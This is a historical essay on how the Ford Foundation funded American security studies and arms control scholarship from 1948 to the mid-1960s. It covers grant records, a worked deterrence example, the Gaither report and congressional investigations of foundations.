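# The Ford Foundation and the Making of American Security Studies and Arms Control Scholarship

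## The foundation, the field and the question of influence

The Ford Foundation is a private American philanthropy that Edsel Ford, then president of the Ford Motor Company, set up in Michigan in 1936. During the 1950s and 1960s it became a leading private patron of security studies, the academic study of war, military force and national defense, then often called strategic studies. It funded research centers at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and other universities, professorships and seminars, and meetings between American and Soviet scientists. Over the same years, scholars developed a body of theory about nuclear weapons, along with a policy program, arms control, that the American and Soviet governments later wrote into treaties. The timing alone doesn't show whether the money shaped the theory or only paid for it.

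### Where the money came from

Edsel Ford's first gift to the foundation was $25,000, and his family ran it as a local charity for about a decade. Edsel died in 1943 and his father Henry in 1947. According to the Ford Foundation, their bequests made it the largest philanthropy in the world. They left it nonvoting stock, so the family kept control of the company. Taxes were also a factor. Financial History (2017) quotes the journalist Dwight Macdonald's observation that if Edsel's children had inherited the shares, they would have had to sell most of them to pay the inheritance tax.

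In *How Much and Who*, the opening chapter of his 1956 book on the foundation, Macdonald describes it as "a large body of money completely surrounded by people who want some." The foundation owned 90 percent of the Ford Motor Company's stock. It carried the shares on its books at $417 million for tax purposes, but Macdonald estimated from the company's earnings that they were really worth $2.5 billion or more. In 1954 the foundation gave away just under $68 million, about four times what the Rockefeller Foundation normally spent in a year and ten times what the Carnegie Corporation did. In 1968 its assets were nearly $4 billion, still more than three times Rockefeller's, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What a Long Strange Trip It's Been*.

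Security studies was a small field, so a tiny share of Ford's budget could keep a university center going for years. One percent of the foundation's spending in 1954 was almost $680,000. Its 182 grants that year included funding for a solar stove in New York and training in village crafts in India.

H. Rowan Gaither, who planned the enlarged foundation, already knew the nuclear strategists. He was a San Francisco lawyer who had spent part of the war as assistant director of MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar. In 1948 he helped turn RAND, an Air Force research project, into an independent corporation, and the foundation supplied $1 million of working capital. Henry Ford II, Edsel's son, then asked Gaither to lead a committee on what the foundation should do with its fortune. Its 1949 report, which Transatlantic Perspectives' *Gaither Report* summarizes, proposed research for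 policy makers, social science and academic exchange. Gaither became president of the foundation in 1953 and stayed on as chairman of RAND. These ties make RAND a poor example of what strategists did without Ford, although they don't prove that Gaither steered anybody's research.

### The study of war before and after the hydrogen bomb

American scholars were studying war before nuclear weapons existed and before Ford became involved. The political scientist David Baldwin (1995), in *Security Studies and the End of the Cold War*, points to Quincy Wright's *A Study of War* (1942), which came out of a research project begun in 1926 that included lawyers, economists, psychologists and others. Wright treated war as a disease to cure, as did most of his colleagues between the world wars, who worked on international law, arbitration, disarmament and collective security. A smaller group asked how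 a state should use or threaten force to protect itself. The historian David Ekbladh traces American security studies to that group, particularly to the historian Edward Mead Earle, who built a security program in the 1930s with help from foundations, universities and government.

Betts (1997), in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, disagrees, saying that historians were the only scholars who had paid much attention to strategy before 1949. Much of the disagreement is about what to count, since Betts counts work on the use of force as an instrument of policy, while Baldwin counts anything about the nature, causes and prevention of war. On either definition there was a field to build on. Columbia University had a course on war and national policy by 1941, and other universities added their own during the war. By 1952 research centers at Princeton, Columbia and Chicago were working on national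 security.

A fission bomb of the 1945 type could wreck a city, but a hydrogen bomb, which gets its energy from fusing hydrogen atoms, could be hundreds of times as powerful. A ballistic missile could carry one between continents in about half an hour. American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence* recounts that NSC 68, a 1950 policy review for President Truman, predicted that the Soviet Union would soon be able to launch a surprise atomic attack, and recommended a large buildup and work on the hydrogen bomb. By the mid-1950s, planners had to consider that a war might be decided in its first hours.

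Betts explains that this drew in civilians because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so generals had no experience to set against a professor's argument. Alain Enthoven, a young Pentagon analyst, reportedly told one general, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." With almost no historical evidence to complicate matters, the subject suited both deduction from a few assumptions and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale who was beginning to work with RAND, had already argued in 1949 that strategy should take economics as its model. Most of the RAND theorists who followed were economists, mathematicians or physicists.

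The questions changed along with the methods. According to Baldwin, scholars between 1945 and 1955 asked what security is, how much of it is worth having at the expense of welfare or liberty, and by what means, military or otherwise, a country should seek it. Over the next ten years they mainly asked how a state could get any political use out of weapons of mass destruction. Baldwin regards the resulting theory as one of the great achievements in the study of international relations, but he also thinks the change narrowed the field. The change happened while Ford's money was arriving in the universities, but Betts's account, in which the bomb itself encouraged abstract theory, would explain much of it even without foundation money.

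### Deterrence, stability and two ways of limiting weapons

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. The strength of that threat depends on the weapons that would survive the attack.

Suppose two hostile countries have 100 single-warhead missiles each. In the vulnerable case, each country keeps its missiles in the open at ten bases, ten to a base. An attacker aims two warheads at each base, 20 in all, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. A base survives only if both warheads fail, which has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, chance of happening. On average, the victim has 4 missiles left and the attacker has 80.

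In the protected case, each missile sits alone in a concrete silo, and a warhead has only a 20 percent chance of destroying the silo it hits. The attacker fires all its missiles, one at each silo, and destroys 20 silos.

| | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the victim has left (average) | Missiles the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable forces | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Protected forces | 100 | 80 | 0 |

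Even when its enemy's forces are vulnerable, a government has little reason to attack out of the blue, because four hydrogen bombs on four cities would still be a catastrophe. In a crisis, however, a leader who believes the enemy is about to fire must compare the 4 missiles that would come back after striking first with the 80 that the enemy would have left if it struck first. Striking first looks like the smaller disaster, and the leader on the other side can make the same calculation. Protecting the forces on both sides removes the temptation. The attacker would have no missiles left and 80 pointing at its cities, while a country that waits would still have 80 to answer with even if it were attacked.

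This second condition, in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis, is called strategic stability. The reasoning is older than most of the university centers that later taught it. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) applies it to the American bomber force, arguing that if striking first is the only defense, any delay risks letting the enemy strike first. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst, brought the vulnerability problem to a wide public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He argued that a country should count what it would have left after an attack, not what it has beforehand, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* summarized it for Air Force readers in 1959. Real forces soon moved toward the second row of the table. The Defense Post (2024) argues that, from 1960 onward, the Air Force's Minuteman missiles in silos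 and the Navy's Polaris missiles in submarines quickly made Wohlstetter's worry outdated.

Both countries in the example have 100 missiles in either case, and only the basing differs. This is why arms control and disarmament can require different policies. Disarmament means reducing weapons toward zero, usually by treaty and under inspection. Arms control means limiting weapons, or how countries deploy and use them, to make war less likely or less destructive without abolishing the weapons. An arms controller may welcome an expensive new submarine if it removes a reason to shoot first. He may also distrust very deep cuts, because once both sides have almost nothing, a few hidden missiles could decide a war.

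The historian Benjamin Wilson is suspicious of how well this reasoning suited the people who made it. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, he argues that leading arms control scientists represented weapons laboratories and contractors, that those ties shaped their arguments about stability, and that they worked hard to present disarmament as utopian. An argument can be convenient and still be correct, and the arithmetic above does not depend on who pays for it. Funders can more easily influence which problems scholars study. Nothing in the example depends on who the two countries are or what they are quarreling about, and a scholar who thought those were the important questions would have needed a different kind of research and someone to fund it.

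### How a patron could shape a field

Suspicion of Ford was common at the time. In 1958 Philip Mechem, president of the Association of American Law Schools, complained about the foundation's plans for legal education. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he told the association's members that whoever pays the piper will call the tune. The proverb combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

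A patron may practice selection, choosing people who already do the work it likes. Ford's civil rights grants of 1965 to 1970 look like selection because by far the most money went to the National Urban League, an organization founded in 1910 that was already moderate. One can recognize selection among scholars by comparing their publications before and after the grant and by looking for applicants the foundation turned down. Selection can change a field without changing anyone's mind, since the people it favors gain students, time and access to officials.

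Steering means changing what grantees do. The Archive Center's example comes from the scholar Megan Ming Francis, who found that the Garland Fund's money moved the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People away from its work on lynching and toward education. Evidence of steering can be a proposal that changes after a talk with a foundation officer, or a topic that a scholar drops when the officer shows no interest. The evidence is stronger if similar scholars without a grant did not change course. Applicants can also guess what a foundation wants and adjust before they write to it, which leaves no record in the files.

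A grant adds capacity when it makes more of the work possible. In December 1955 Ford announced $210 million to help raise faculty salaries at all 615 private colleges and universities, so it hardly chose among them. If capacity was what mattered in security studies, posts and publications should have multiplied while the mix of questions stayed much the same, and output should have fallen when the money stopped. Most grants combine these effects. For example, an endowment for a center full of game theorists favors game theory over other approaches and also increases the amount of it produced.

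When a book follows a grant, the sequence is weak evidence that the grant produced the book. In 1954 Ford gave $1.5 million in general support to the Council on Foreign Relations, a private policy institute in New York. In 1957 the Council's study of nuclear strategy was published as Henry Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*. Ford's money may have produced the book, but it is equally possible that the Council paid for the study from other funds, or that it would have taken up the subject without Ford's support once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. To claim that the grant caused the book, one has to say what would have happened without the grant.

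No single kind of evidence can establish the foundation's influence on the field. Grant records show who received money, when, and for what stated purpose, but not whether the recipient's work changed. The foundation's internal papers are better evidence of motive, but officers wrote many of them to win the trustees' approval. Minutes and recollections of the Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control let a historian follow an argument as it passed between people, though participants tend to overstate their own influence. Any shift in questions or methods would have to appear in the published scholarship, whatever its cause. Comparison with other patrons, and with approaches that went unfunded, comes closest to a control group. Government decisions help answer a separate question, whether the ideas had any effect outside the universities. The years when Ford's funding lapsed and then returned are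 the nearest thing to an experiment, although the Vietnam War was changing the field at the same time.

The main events fall within thirty years. RAND became a corporation in 1948, and Gaither's committee reported in 1949. MIT founded its Center for International Studies (CENIS) in the early 1950s, and Harvard opened its Center for International Affairs (CFIA) in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The two centers began their joint seminar in 1960. From 1963 Ford paid for the Soviet-American Disarmament Study (SADS), a series of meetings between Soviet and American scientists and scholars. McGeorge Bundy, until then national security adviser, took over the foundation in 1966, early in the decline of American interest in security studies that Baldwin dates from 1965. In 1973 the foundation's board approved new money for university programs in arms control and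 international security, and by 1978 the foundation was endowing such programs so that they could outlast its grants.

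## Grant records: what Ford paid for

In 1965 the Ford Foundation had no budget heading for security studies. Its *Annual Report 1965* (1965) lists a $550,000 grant to London's Institute for Strategic Studies under "Atlantic Cooperation," along with a project to help Greece and Turkey cooperate on tourism and irrigation. Harvard and Columbia received far more for international studies, including foreign policy, but the foundation counted that money as spending on education. To find out what Ford spent on security studies, one has to go through the grants individually and decide what each was for.

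In fiscal 1965 (October 1964 through September 1965), the foundation made $352.2 million of new commitments, approved $281.6 million of grants and paid out $252.9 million on grants. A commitment can be money the trustees have set aside for future grants, and a payment can be for a grant approved years earlier. Adding a commitment from one year to a grant from the next may therefore count the same money twice.

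### The grants from 1948 to 1965

The table includes several large university grants in which security was at most one subject among many. The Harvard Crimson reported the January 1958 grant at the time, and its later editorial *Spending $12.5 Million* describes the Harvard grant of 1959 or 1960. The sums for 1960 and 1961 come from Philanthropy Roundtable's *Area Studies Programs*. The SADS entry is based on the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the project's papers, and the 1965 entries are based on the Ford Foundation's accounts.

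The 2026 values are rough conversions based on American consumer prices. University costs have generally risen faster than consumer prices, so the same professorships and buildings would probably cost more today than the amounts listed.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | In 2026 dollars | Purpose and terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | RAND | $1 million | $14 million | Working capital for the new corporation; division between gift and loan unconfirmed |
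| Early 1950s | CENIS, at MIT | Unconfirmed | | Unconfirmed |
| 1954 | Council on Foreign Relations | $1.5 million | $18 million | General support |
| January 1958 | Harvard: the CFIA and the Graduate School of Public Administration | $1 million | $11 million | Half to each; the center's half for running costs and two part-endowed professorships |
| 1959 or 1960 | Harvard's existing international centers | Unconfirmed | | About five years of support |
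| 1960 | Several universities | $15 million | $170 million | Study of the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe, East Asia and the Middle East |
| From 1960 | The Cambridge seminar | Unconfirmed | | Unconfirmed |
| 1961 | Indiana, Northwestern, Michigan, Notre Dame, Yale, Princeton, Washington and others | $21 million | $230 million | Area studies programs |
| 1963 | American Academy of Arts and Sciences, for SADS | Unconfirmed | | Project grant, which Ford extended several times |
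| Before October 1964 | Institute for Strategic Studies | Unconfirmed | | Earlier support, with $17,500 still to pay |
| 1965 | Harvard | $12.5 million | $130 million | Professorships and a building for international studies |
| 1965 | Columbia | $10.9 million | $115 million | Professorships and a building for international studies |
| 1965 | University of California | $7 million | $75 million | International programs at Berkeley and Los Angeles |
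| 1965 | Duke, Northwestern, Denver and Notre Dame | $4 million | $42 million | Newer international programs |
| 1965 | Institute for Strategic Studies | $550,000 | $6 million | Research, conferences, publications, translations, library and a more international staff |

The confirmed amounts add up to about $74 million. Only $1.55 million of that, or 2 percent, went to RAND and the Institute for Strategic Studies, the organizations that worked mainly on military questions. But most of the unconfirmed amounts were for security and arms control: the seminar, SADS, earlier support for the institute, and whatever CENIS spent on military subjects. The true proportion was therefore higher than 2 percent, though the missing grants would have to be very large to make security the main item.

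The date and amount of Harvard's 1959 or 1960 grant are both uncertain. The Harvard Crimson placed it in late 1959. An archival catalogue entry, SNAC's *Report on International Studies at Harvard submitted to the Ford Foundation*, gives April 1960 as the date of a report that Harvard sent to the foundation. Harvard may have written the report to account for money it already had, or to request money that the student editors later misdated. In the second case, the grant may be part of the $15 million for 1960, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

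Unlike the other awards, RAND's $1 million was working capital, which pays the staff while an organization waits for its customers to pay their bills. For example, a contractor that spends $250,000 a month and waits three months to be paid needs $750,000 to cover the wait, even if its contracts cover every cost. RAND already had the Air Force as a customer and analysts to do the work. Without Ford, the Air Force would probably have kept paying for much the same research under some other arrangement, at least for a while. It is harder to say whether RAND's staff would have had as much freedom to choose their problems or to publish.

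### One million dollars at Harvard

The January 1958 grant is small enough to trace in full. It went to the center that opened at Harvard that autumn as the CFIA, though the Harvard Crimson called it the Center for International Studies, which was also the name of MIT's center. The Harvard center already had a director, Robert Bowie, a former head of policy planning at the State Department. He was still choosing faculty and asking other foundations and individuals for money.

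Half of Ford's $1 million went to the Graduate School of Public Administration for area studies and development. The school planned to train government officials from poor countries, research China's recent economic history, and bring five to eight college teachers to Harvard each year to study East Asia.

The center allotted $100,000 of its own $500,000 to general running costs, at $20,000 a year for five years, and put the other $400,000 toward endowing two professorships. Harvard was to supply the rest of the endowment.

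Harvard had no obligation once the five years of $20,000 annual payments ended. It could close the center, find another donor or pay the bills itself. A director with that kind of money can hire a secretary and invite visitors, but he knows from the start that he will soon have to ask for more. If the same foundation is the most likely source, he has a reason to keep its officers happy.

Endowing a professorship commits a university for much longer, because it has to keep filling the chair after the first professor retires, whether or not the subject is still in fashion. A grant that covers only part of the endowment also commits other money to the same subject. Suppose a professor cost $20,000 a year in salary and expenses, and Harvard spent 4 percent of its endowment annually (both figures are invented). Each chair would then need an endowment of $500,000. If Ford's $400,000 were split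 evenly between two chairs, Harvard would have to find another $300,000 for each, or $600,000 in all.

Once the university has the endowment, the foundation has nothing left to withhold, and the second holder of the chair may disagree with everything the first one taught. Part-endowment is therefore an effective way to add capacity, but it gives the donor little control over what gets studied. The donor's main influence comes at the beginning, when it agrees on a field with the university and the university appoints someone to it.

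Only part of this money was for security studies. The center announced five subjects: political-military strategy, the Atlantic community, the problems of underdeveloped countries, the Far East and international affairs. If the center had divided its half equally among them, strategy would have received $100,000, a tenth of the sum in the headline. The actual share depended on whom Bowie hired. If he had filled both endowed chairs with strategists, strategy would have received most of the center's half.

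### Core grants and project grants

Both parts of the center's half were core money, which pays for a center's general operations or endowment. A project grant pays for one stated study, and the recipient can't switch the money to an unrelated subject. In 1965, for example, Ford gave the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, $200,000 to study political development in Latin America, with detailed work on institutions and leadership in Chile and Colombia.

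A foundation may be able to steer the holders of core grants as well as project grants, depending on when it pays them. A recipient still waiting for most of its money has more reason to listen to the foundation than one that has already received most of it. Ford granted Harvard $12.5 million in fiscal 1965 and paid $10 million of it before the year ended. It paid Columbia $8.4 million of $10.9 million. The Institute for Strategic Studies could spend its $550,000 on broad purposes, much like a university center, but Ford still owed it two-thirds of the money at the end of the year.

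SADS had a more continuous relationship with the foundation. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Ford updated and extended the grant several times before it expired after the last meeting, in August 1975. Folder titles in the archive refer to at least six reports or submissions to Ford between 1964 and 1969, and to a long correspondence about renewal from September 1968 to July 1970. Each renewal gave a foundation officer a chance to ask for something different, but the folder titles don't show whether anyone did.

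Ford's grant to Harvard in 1959 or 1960 left most of the decisions to the university, which seems to have passed them on to its research centers. According to The Harvard Crimson, the existing centers took shares large enough to last five years and spent them with little oversight. An arrangement like this favors whoever already has a center, and it can exclude a subject without one even if the foundation has no preference for one method over another.

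Ford's 1965 grants to Harvard and Columbia were meant to help endow professorships and construct central buildings, since both universities had their international programs scattered across campus. A building commits a university to paying for heating, repairs and staff for as long as it stands. It also brings together scholars who might otherwise rarely meet, which can affect what they work on even without instruction from a donor.

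### Area studies, development and the security share

Ford also spent a great deal on area studies, which combines the languages, history, politics and economics of a region and covered the countries and conflicts that the missile example left out. It began by funding individuals. Philanthropy Roundtable puts Ford's fellowships for students and established scholars at $35 million over two and a half decades. According to the Ford Foundation, about 1,400 advanced students received Foreign Area Fellowships between 1952 and 1965. Ford turned to programs and centers only when there were enough specialists to staff them, with the $15 million of 1960 and the $21 million of 1961.

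In 1965 Ford gave $4.2 million to continue the Foreign Area Fellowships, $3 million to the Center for Applied Linguistics for work on language teaching, $2.65 million to five universities for Latin American studies, and $1 million to the Social Science Research Council, mainly for about 75 scholars of modern China and its neighbors. Together these came to almost twenty times the grant to the Institute for Strategic Studies.

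Across the universities as a whole, Ford paid for much more regional knowledge than strategic theory, which is evidence against the claim that its money turned American scholars away from the particulars of foreign countries and toward abstract theory. A narrower version of the claim could still be true. Ford may have paid for both kinds of knowledge but in separate programs, so that a deterrence theorist could work down the hall from a Soviet specialist and never need his expertise. Grant totals can't settle that, because it depends on which scholars read and argued with each other.

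From 1936 to 1965, Ford spent $327.9 million on overseas development, $205.4 million on international training and research, and $95.4 million on international affairs. Together, the three made up about a quarter of the foundation's spending of roughly $2.5 billion.

Some of the development work was housed in the security centers. The Harvard Crimson traced Harvard's Development Advisory Service to an economic advisory office that the economist Edward Mason and the Ford Foundation set up in Pakistan at its government's request, followed by another in Iran. Mason later reorganized the work as a semi-independent part of the CFIA, which handled the contracts. The total Ford funding that passed through the CFIA therefore overstates what Ford spent there on security studies, because it includes money for economic advisers in Pakistan.

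For fiscal 1965 it is possible to put limits on the security share. International Training and Research and International Affairs, the two programs that supported work of this kind, approved $64.5 million in grants between them. What counts as security makes most of the difference:

| What counts as security studies | Amount | Share of the two programs | Share of all Ford grants |
|---|---|---|---|
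| The Institute for Strategic Studies alone | $0.55 million | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| The institute, plus grants for international law and the peaceful settlement of disputes | $1.3 million | 2% | 0.5% |
| All of these, plus a fifth of the Harvard and Columbia grants | $6 million | 9% | 2% |

The second row uses Baldwin's broad definition of the field. It adds $600,000 for the American Society of International Law, whose plans included studies of internal wars and peacekeeping, and $150,000 for a meeting of Supreme Court justices from many countries. Other law grants could also be included, but they would not change the result much.

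The one-fifth share in the last row is a guess based on the CFIA's 1958 list of five subjects, and it is probably too high. Harvard's 1965 grant covered law, public administration, education, economics, government and social relations as well as foreign policy, and some of it was for construction. Columbia's included journalism. Nine percent is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate. A historian with access to Harvard's accounts could produce a much better figure.

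A similar calculation for the whole period is less certain. RAND's working capital, the Council on Foreign Relations grant, the CFIA's half of the 1958 grant and the 1965 grant to the Institute for Strategic Studies total $3.55 million, a little over 1 percent of what the two programs spent through 1965. If the unconfirmed grants came to three times that $3.55 million, the total share would be just under 5 percent. Including part of the big university grants would raise it slightly. Security and arms control very likely received less than a tenth of Ford's spending on international scholarship, and well under a tenth of everything it gave.

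Even so, one of the CFIA's endowed chairs could support a strategist for a career, and universities had few posts for strategists in 1958. Measuring Ford's importance as a funder would require its share of all the money that reached academic security studies, which can't be calculated without the other patrons' accounts.

### What other patrons were spending

Time reported that Ford made 37 grants totaling $22.3 million in its first year of national operations, when its president, Paul Hoffman, gave reducing international tensions as one of its aims. Macdonald's comparison for 1954 implies that Ford's total was already more than either Rockefeller or Carnegie normally gave in a year for all purposes, about $17 million and $7 million respectively.

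These totals reveal little about which foundation led in security studies, because a smaller foundation could spend a larger share of its money on the field. The Rockefeller Foundation was certainly active in it, and its *Annual Report 1956* has entries for Princeton's Center of International Studies and Columbia's School of International Affairs. Philanthropy Roundtable also credits Rockefeller and Carnegie with the academic centers for Russian studies at Columbia and Harvard, while Ford was still concentrating on individuals.

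The Rockefeller Foundation also funded the CFIA. Its *Annual Report 1960* (1960) lists the center under "The Quest for Development," near a grant for libraries on economic development. So within two years of opening, the CFIA had money from at least two large foundations, one of which had classified it as part of the effort against poverty. Bowie could have used Rockefeller's grant for economists and spent more of Ford's on strategists, or the reverse, so the label on either grant is a poor guide to what that donor added.

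Government money is harder still to compare. The Ford Foundation reported that public spending on education, health, welfare and similar causes had passed 10 percent of national output by about 1959, while private giving of every kind was about 2 percent. Neither figure isolates research on war. Some of the government money that reached university researchers was secret into the 1960s, so even a complete set of published accounts would understate it. Ford's $1 million for RAND appears once in the table, whereas the Air Force paid for research there year after year. To compare the two, one would have to decide whether the Air Force contracts count as patronage or as the purchase of advice.

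### Conversations, refusals and work already under way

On April 30, 1968, the SADS committee met with the Ford Foundation. On June 17, someone wrote to Francis Sutton of the foundation about extending the grant. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences has a folder for each event. An annual report would have shown at most that the foundation extended a grant, not what the two sides discussed during those seven weeks. The foundation's officers may have suggested new subjects, the committee may have guessed what the officers wanted, or the two sides may have discussed practical matters such as travel costs.

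Published accounts can omit a grant. The index of Ford's 1965 report does not list the American Academy, although the committee prepared a submission to Ford that May and its next report to the foundation covered the period from April 1965 onward. Ford may have paid the first grant in full before the fiscal year began and approved the next one after it ended, or it may have sent the money through another organization. A historian who used only that year's report would conclude that Ford had no part in the project.

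The lack of information about rejected applications is a bigger gap. Suppose a foundation supports five game theorists and one diplomatic historian. If ten of each applied, it rejected half the game theorists and nine-tenths of the historians, which suggests a strong preference for game theory. If ten game theorists and only two historians applied, it accepted half of each group. The published list of grants would be the same in both cases, so without the rejected applications, nobody can tell whether the foundation preferred game theory or received more proposals from game theorists. Even a complete set of applications would leave out historians who never applied because they had heard that Ford wasn't interested.

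A grant's stated purpose also doesn't show what the money changed. If Harvard would otherwise have given the CFIA the same $20,000 a year from its own funds, Ford's grant in effect paid for whatever Harvard did with the money it saved, which may have had nothing to do with security studies. The center would probably have opened anyway, since it had a director, an opening date and a list of subjects, and was approaching other donors. It is less certain that the endowed professorships would have been created without Ford, because few universities put large sums into a new field unless someone else offers to pay part of the cost.

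SADS was in the works even longer before its grant. Its organizers began in 1961 and had written proposals and looked for money by the time Ford agreed to pay in 1963, so the foundation didn't invent the project. But the first meeting with the Soviet side took place only in June 1964. Lack of money may have delayed it, and so may the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Academy's vice president, Mikhail Millionshchikov, had to secure its cooperation before anyone could meet, and Ford's funding couldn't guarantee that he would.

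## The foundation's own papers: why it gave

In the autumn of 1948 H. Rowan Gaither's study committee began asking people what the Ford Foundation should do with its money. It eventually consulted more than a thousand, including university presidents, military officers, union leaders, businessmen and United Nations officials. The committee condensed 22 special reports into a 140-page report, which it gave to the trustees in November 1949 without naming anybody it had consulted. The trustees accepted the plan in September 1950. The historian Chaves (2009) goes through the report page by page in *Democracia e bem-estar social segundo a militância liberal-democrata*.

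### The Gaither report

The committee regarded war as the main threat to human welfare and put the establishment of peace first among five program areas. The others were democracy, the economy, education, and individual behavior and human relations. It counted poverty, disease, racial conflict and political oppression among the causes of war, but it doubted that relieving them would be enough to prevent war, since countries might also fight over power regardless of how well their people lived. The committee still made economic and social development its main goal, although that doubt could have led to a program on military force.

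According to Chaves, the plan for the first area was to supply the State Department with information from overseas, to advise the American government and the United Nations on military and security questions, and to train leaders, especially for poor countries. The security advice was the closest the plan came to security studies, and it did not require a new academic field or imply a preference for game theory over diplomatic history. Transatlantic Perspectives notes that the committee also wanted to bring foreign scholars and writers to the United States for limited periods. Harvard's CFIA later did something similar with its visiting fellows.

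The area listed first did not receive the most money. From 1951 through 1954, education received almost half of what the foundation gave, and international programs less than a third. The trustees were thinking more of psychology and sociology than of missiles when they summed up the plan in 1950 and wrote that the need underlying all the problems was "to acquire more knowledge of man," a line The Harvard Crimson later quoted.

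The committee also wanted the social sciences to come ahead of medicine and the natural sciences, though it did not exclude those. It warned the foundation not to identify itself publicly with a political or social platform, a mistake it thought the Carnegie Corporation had made. It said Ford should support work in disputed fields, such as race relations and the economics of medicine, without announcing which side it favored. It advised officers and trustees to prefer private, informal communication and to keep their reasons to themselves.

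Chaves thinks this advice was meant to hide a political program. A more innocent explanation is that a foundation that wants honest research has good reason not to tell scholars what it hopes they'll find. Either way, officers who followed the advice would have written little about their motives, so the lack of an incriminating letter in the files is weaker evidence of innocence than it would be if officers had been encouraged to write freely.

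Gaither was chairman of RAND while he planned this, and other planners had military connections too. Donald Marquis, the psychologist in charge of the social science division, had headed a committee that coordinated military spending on social research. Charles Lauritsen, in charge of natural science, was a consultant to the Office of Naval Research. These men were used to the government paying civilians to study its problems, and they knew many of those civilians. Two of the seven trustees who approved the plan, Karl Compton of MIT and Dean Donald David of Harvard's business school, also had ties to the universities that later ran the Cambridge seminar.

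The overlap does not show that RAND's research agenda passed into the foundation's. Gaither was well placed to give military strategy its own program, but he didn't. The report was also not the reason Ford helped RAND, since the working capital came in 1948, before the committee had reached any conclusions. RAND more likely mattered later and less formally, when a Ford officer needed an opinion on a proposal about nuclear weapons and most of the people qualified to give one had worked at RAND. Referees' letters would be the place to look for evidence of this.

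### What Congress made risky

Marquis worried about politics before Congress took an interest in Ford. In 1950 he advised the foundation to stop using the term "social science" because people associated it with social reform and socialism. He wanted social scientists to resemble physicians, who diagnose particular faults and have no plan for rebuilding society. Hauptmann (2009), in *The Constitution of Behavioralism*, found the advice in Ford's archives, along with a 1972 interview in which Marquis also said that a new name, "behavioral sciences," allowed the foundation to define a field for itself instead of accepting the existing ones.

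In April 1952 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Eugene Cox, a Georgia Democrat, to find out whether foundations were paying for "un-American and subversive activities." The committee had less than six months to work after it got its money. It sent questionnaires to more than 1,500 organizations, and its *Final Report of the Select Committee to Investigate Foundations and Other Organizations* (1953) was mostly friendly. The committee concluded that foundations had given money to some Communists and sympathizers, but that few of them had gained any influence over a foundation and the mistakes were mainly due to gullibility. Joseph Kiger, the committee's research director, later used its files to write *Operating Principles of the Larger Foundations*, which, according to its preface, was sponsored by the Russell Sage Foundation.

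Some of the committee's advice could still have affected a program in international studies. The committee defended university work on Russia, arguing that studying a subject is different from advocating it, but said the people who did this work needed "meticulous screening." It also thought the Guggenheim Foundation had been especially exposed because it gave money to individuals, who are harder to check than institutions. A cautious foundation officer could have concluded that a grant to Harvard was safer than a fellowship for a scholar unknown in Washington.

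Ford's officials told the committee that their spending abroad advanced the interests of the United States and that they wouldn't do it otherwise. They were answering congressmen whose job was to decide whether foundations were disloyal, and they could hardly have given a different answer, so their testimony shouldn't be treated as a confession that the foundation was an arm of foreign policy. It is better evidence of what Ford thought it safe to say than of why it gave.

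The committee also asked whether foundations, by granting and withholding money, had moved the center of gravity of universities outside the universities themselves. It said well-informed people had raised this question, but it did not think it knew enough to offer a view. The question is close to asking whether Ford steered its grantees.

Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican who had served under Cox, was dissatisfied with the first investigation and led a second in 1953 and 1954. His research director, Norman Dodd, set out the complaints about the first, including that it had not investigated Ford. Dodd (1954), in *Dodd Report to the Reece Committee on Foundations*, defined political activity to include favoring "attitudes normally expected to lead to legislative action." By that standard, a professor who recommended either a nuclear test ban or more missiles would be engaged in politics.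 Wormser (1958), in *Foundations*, retold the charges from the investigators' side, with a foreword by Reece, in the same year that Ford made its grant to the CFIA.

The investigations probably affected whom Ford was willing to support more than whether it funded work on the Soviet Union. Ford went on paying for students of Russia throughout the 1950s, and by 1963 it was paying for Americans to meet Soviet scientists. But a former State Department official at Harvard was easier to defend before a hostile congressman than a pacifist who rejected deterrence. If foundation officers thought this way, they could have narrowed the range of questions in security studies without holding any opinion about nuclear strategy. The best evidence of such thinking would be rejected proposals from critics of deterrence.

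The board closed the Behavioral Sciences program in 1957. The program's director, Bernard Berelson, guessed that it had made enemies by taking the initiative, by refusing to give departments money to spend as they liked, and by seeming to have a "line." The first two sound like complaints from universities, and the third could have come from universities or Congress. Hauptmann leaves open whether any of them explains the board's decision.

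### How Harvard got its center

In 1953 Ford offered to pay for a study of the behavioral sciences at Harvard, as it did at four other universities. The CFIA began with this offer, which was unrelated to nuclear weapons, according to the historian David Atkinson's *In Theory and In Practice*, published by Harvard's Center for International Affairs. Harvard accepted, and in June 1954 a faculty committee produced a 500-page report.

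Much of what is known about the 1954 report comes from Hyland, an opponent of the center. In *Can We Know the Dancer from the Dance?*, he describes interviewing Robert Bowie and two colleagues as a student journalist in the 1969-70 academic year, then borrowing the report from the dean's office. Only one of the 60 pages of recommendations concerned an international center, which the committee suggested should study cultural differences and the domestic sources of foreign policy. A second committee reviewed the recommendations and found the center interesting but not essential. One of the professors interviewed had complained about the fashion for mathematical models, and others feared that big projects, especially "interdisciplinary" ones, would get priority for foundation money.

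Ford had therefore paid for the review in which the idea of a center appeared, but the faculty came up with the idea, and neither subject they suggested was strategy. Harvard then did nothing about the idea for more than a year.

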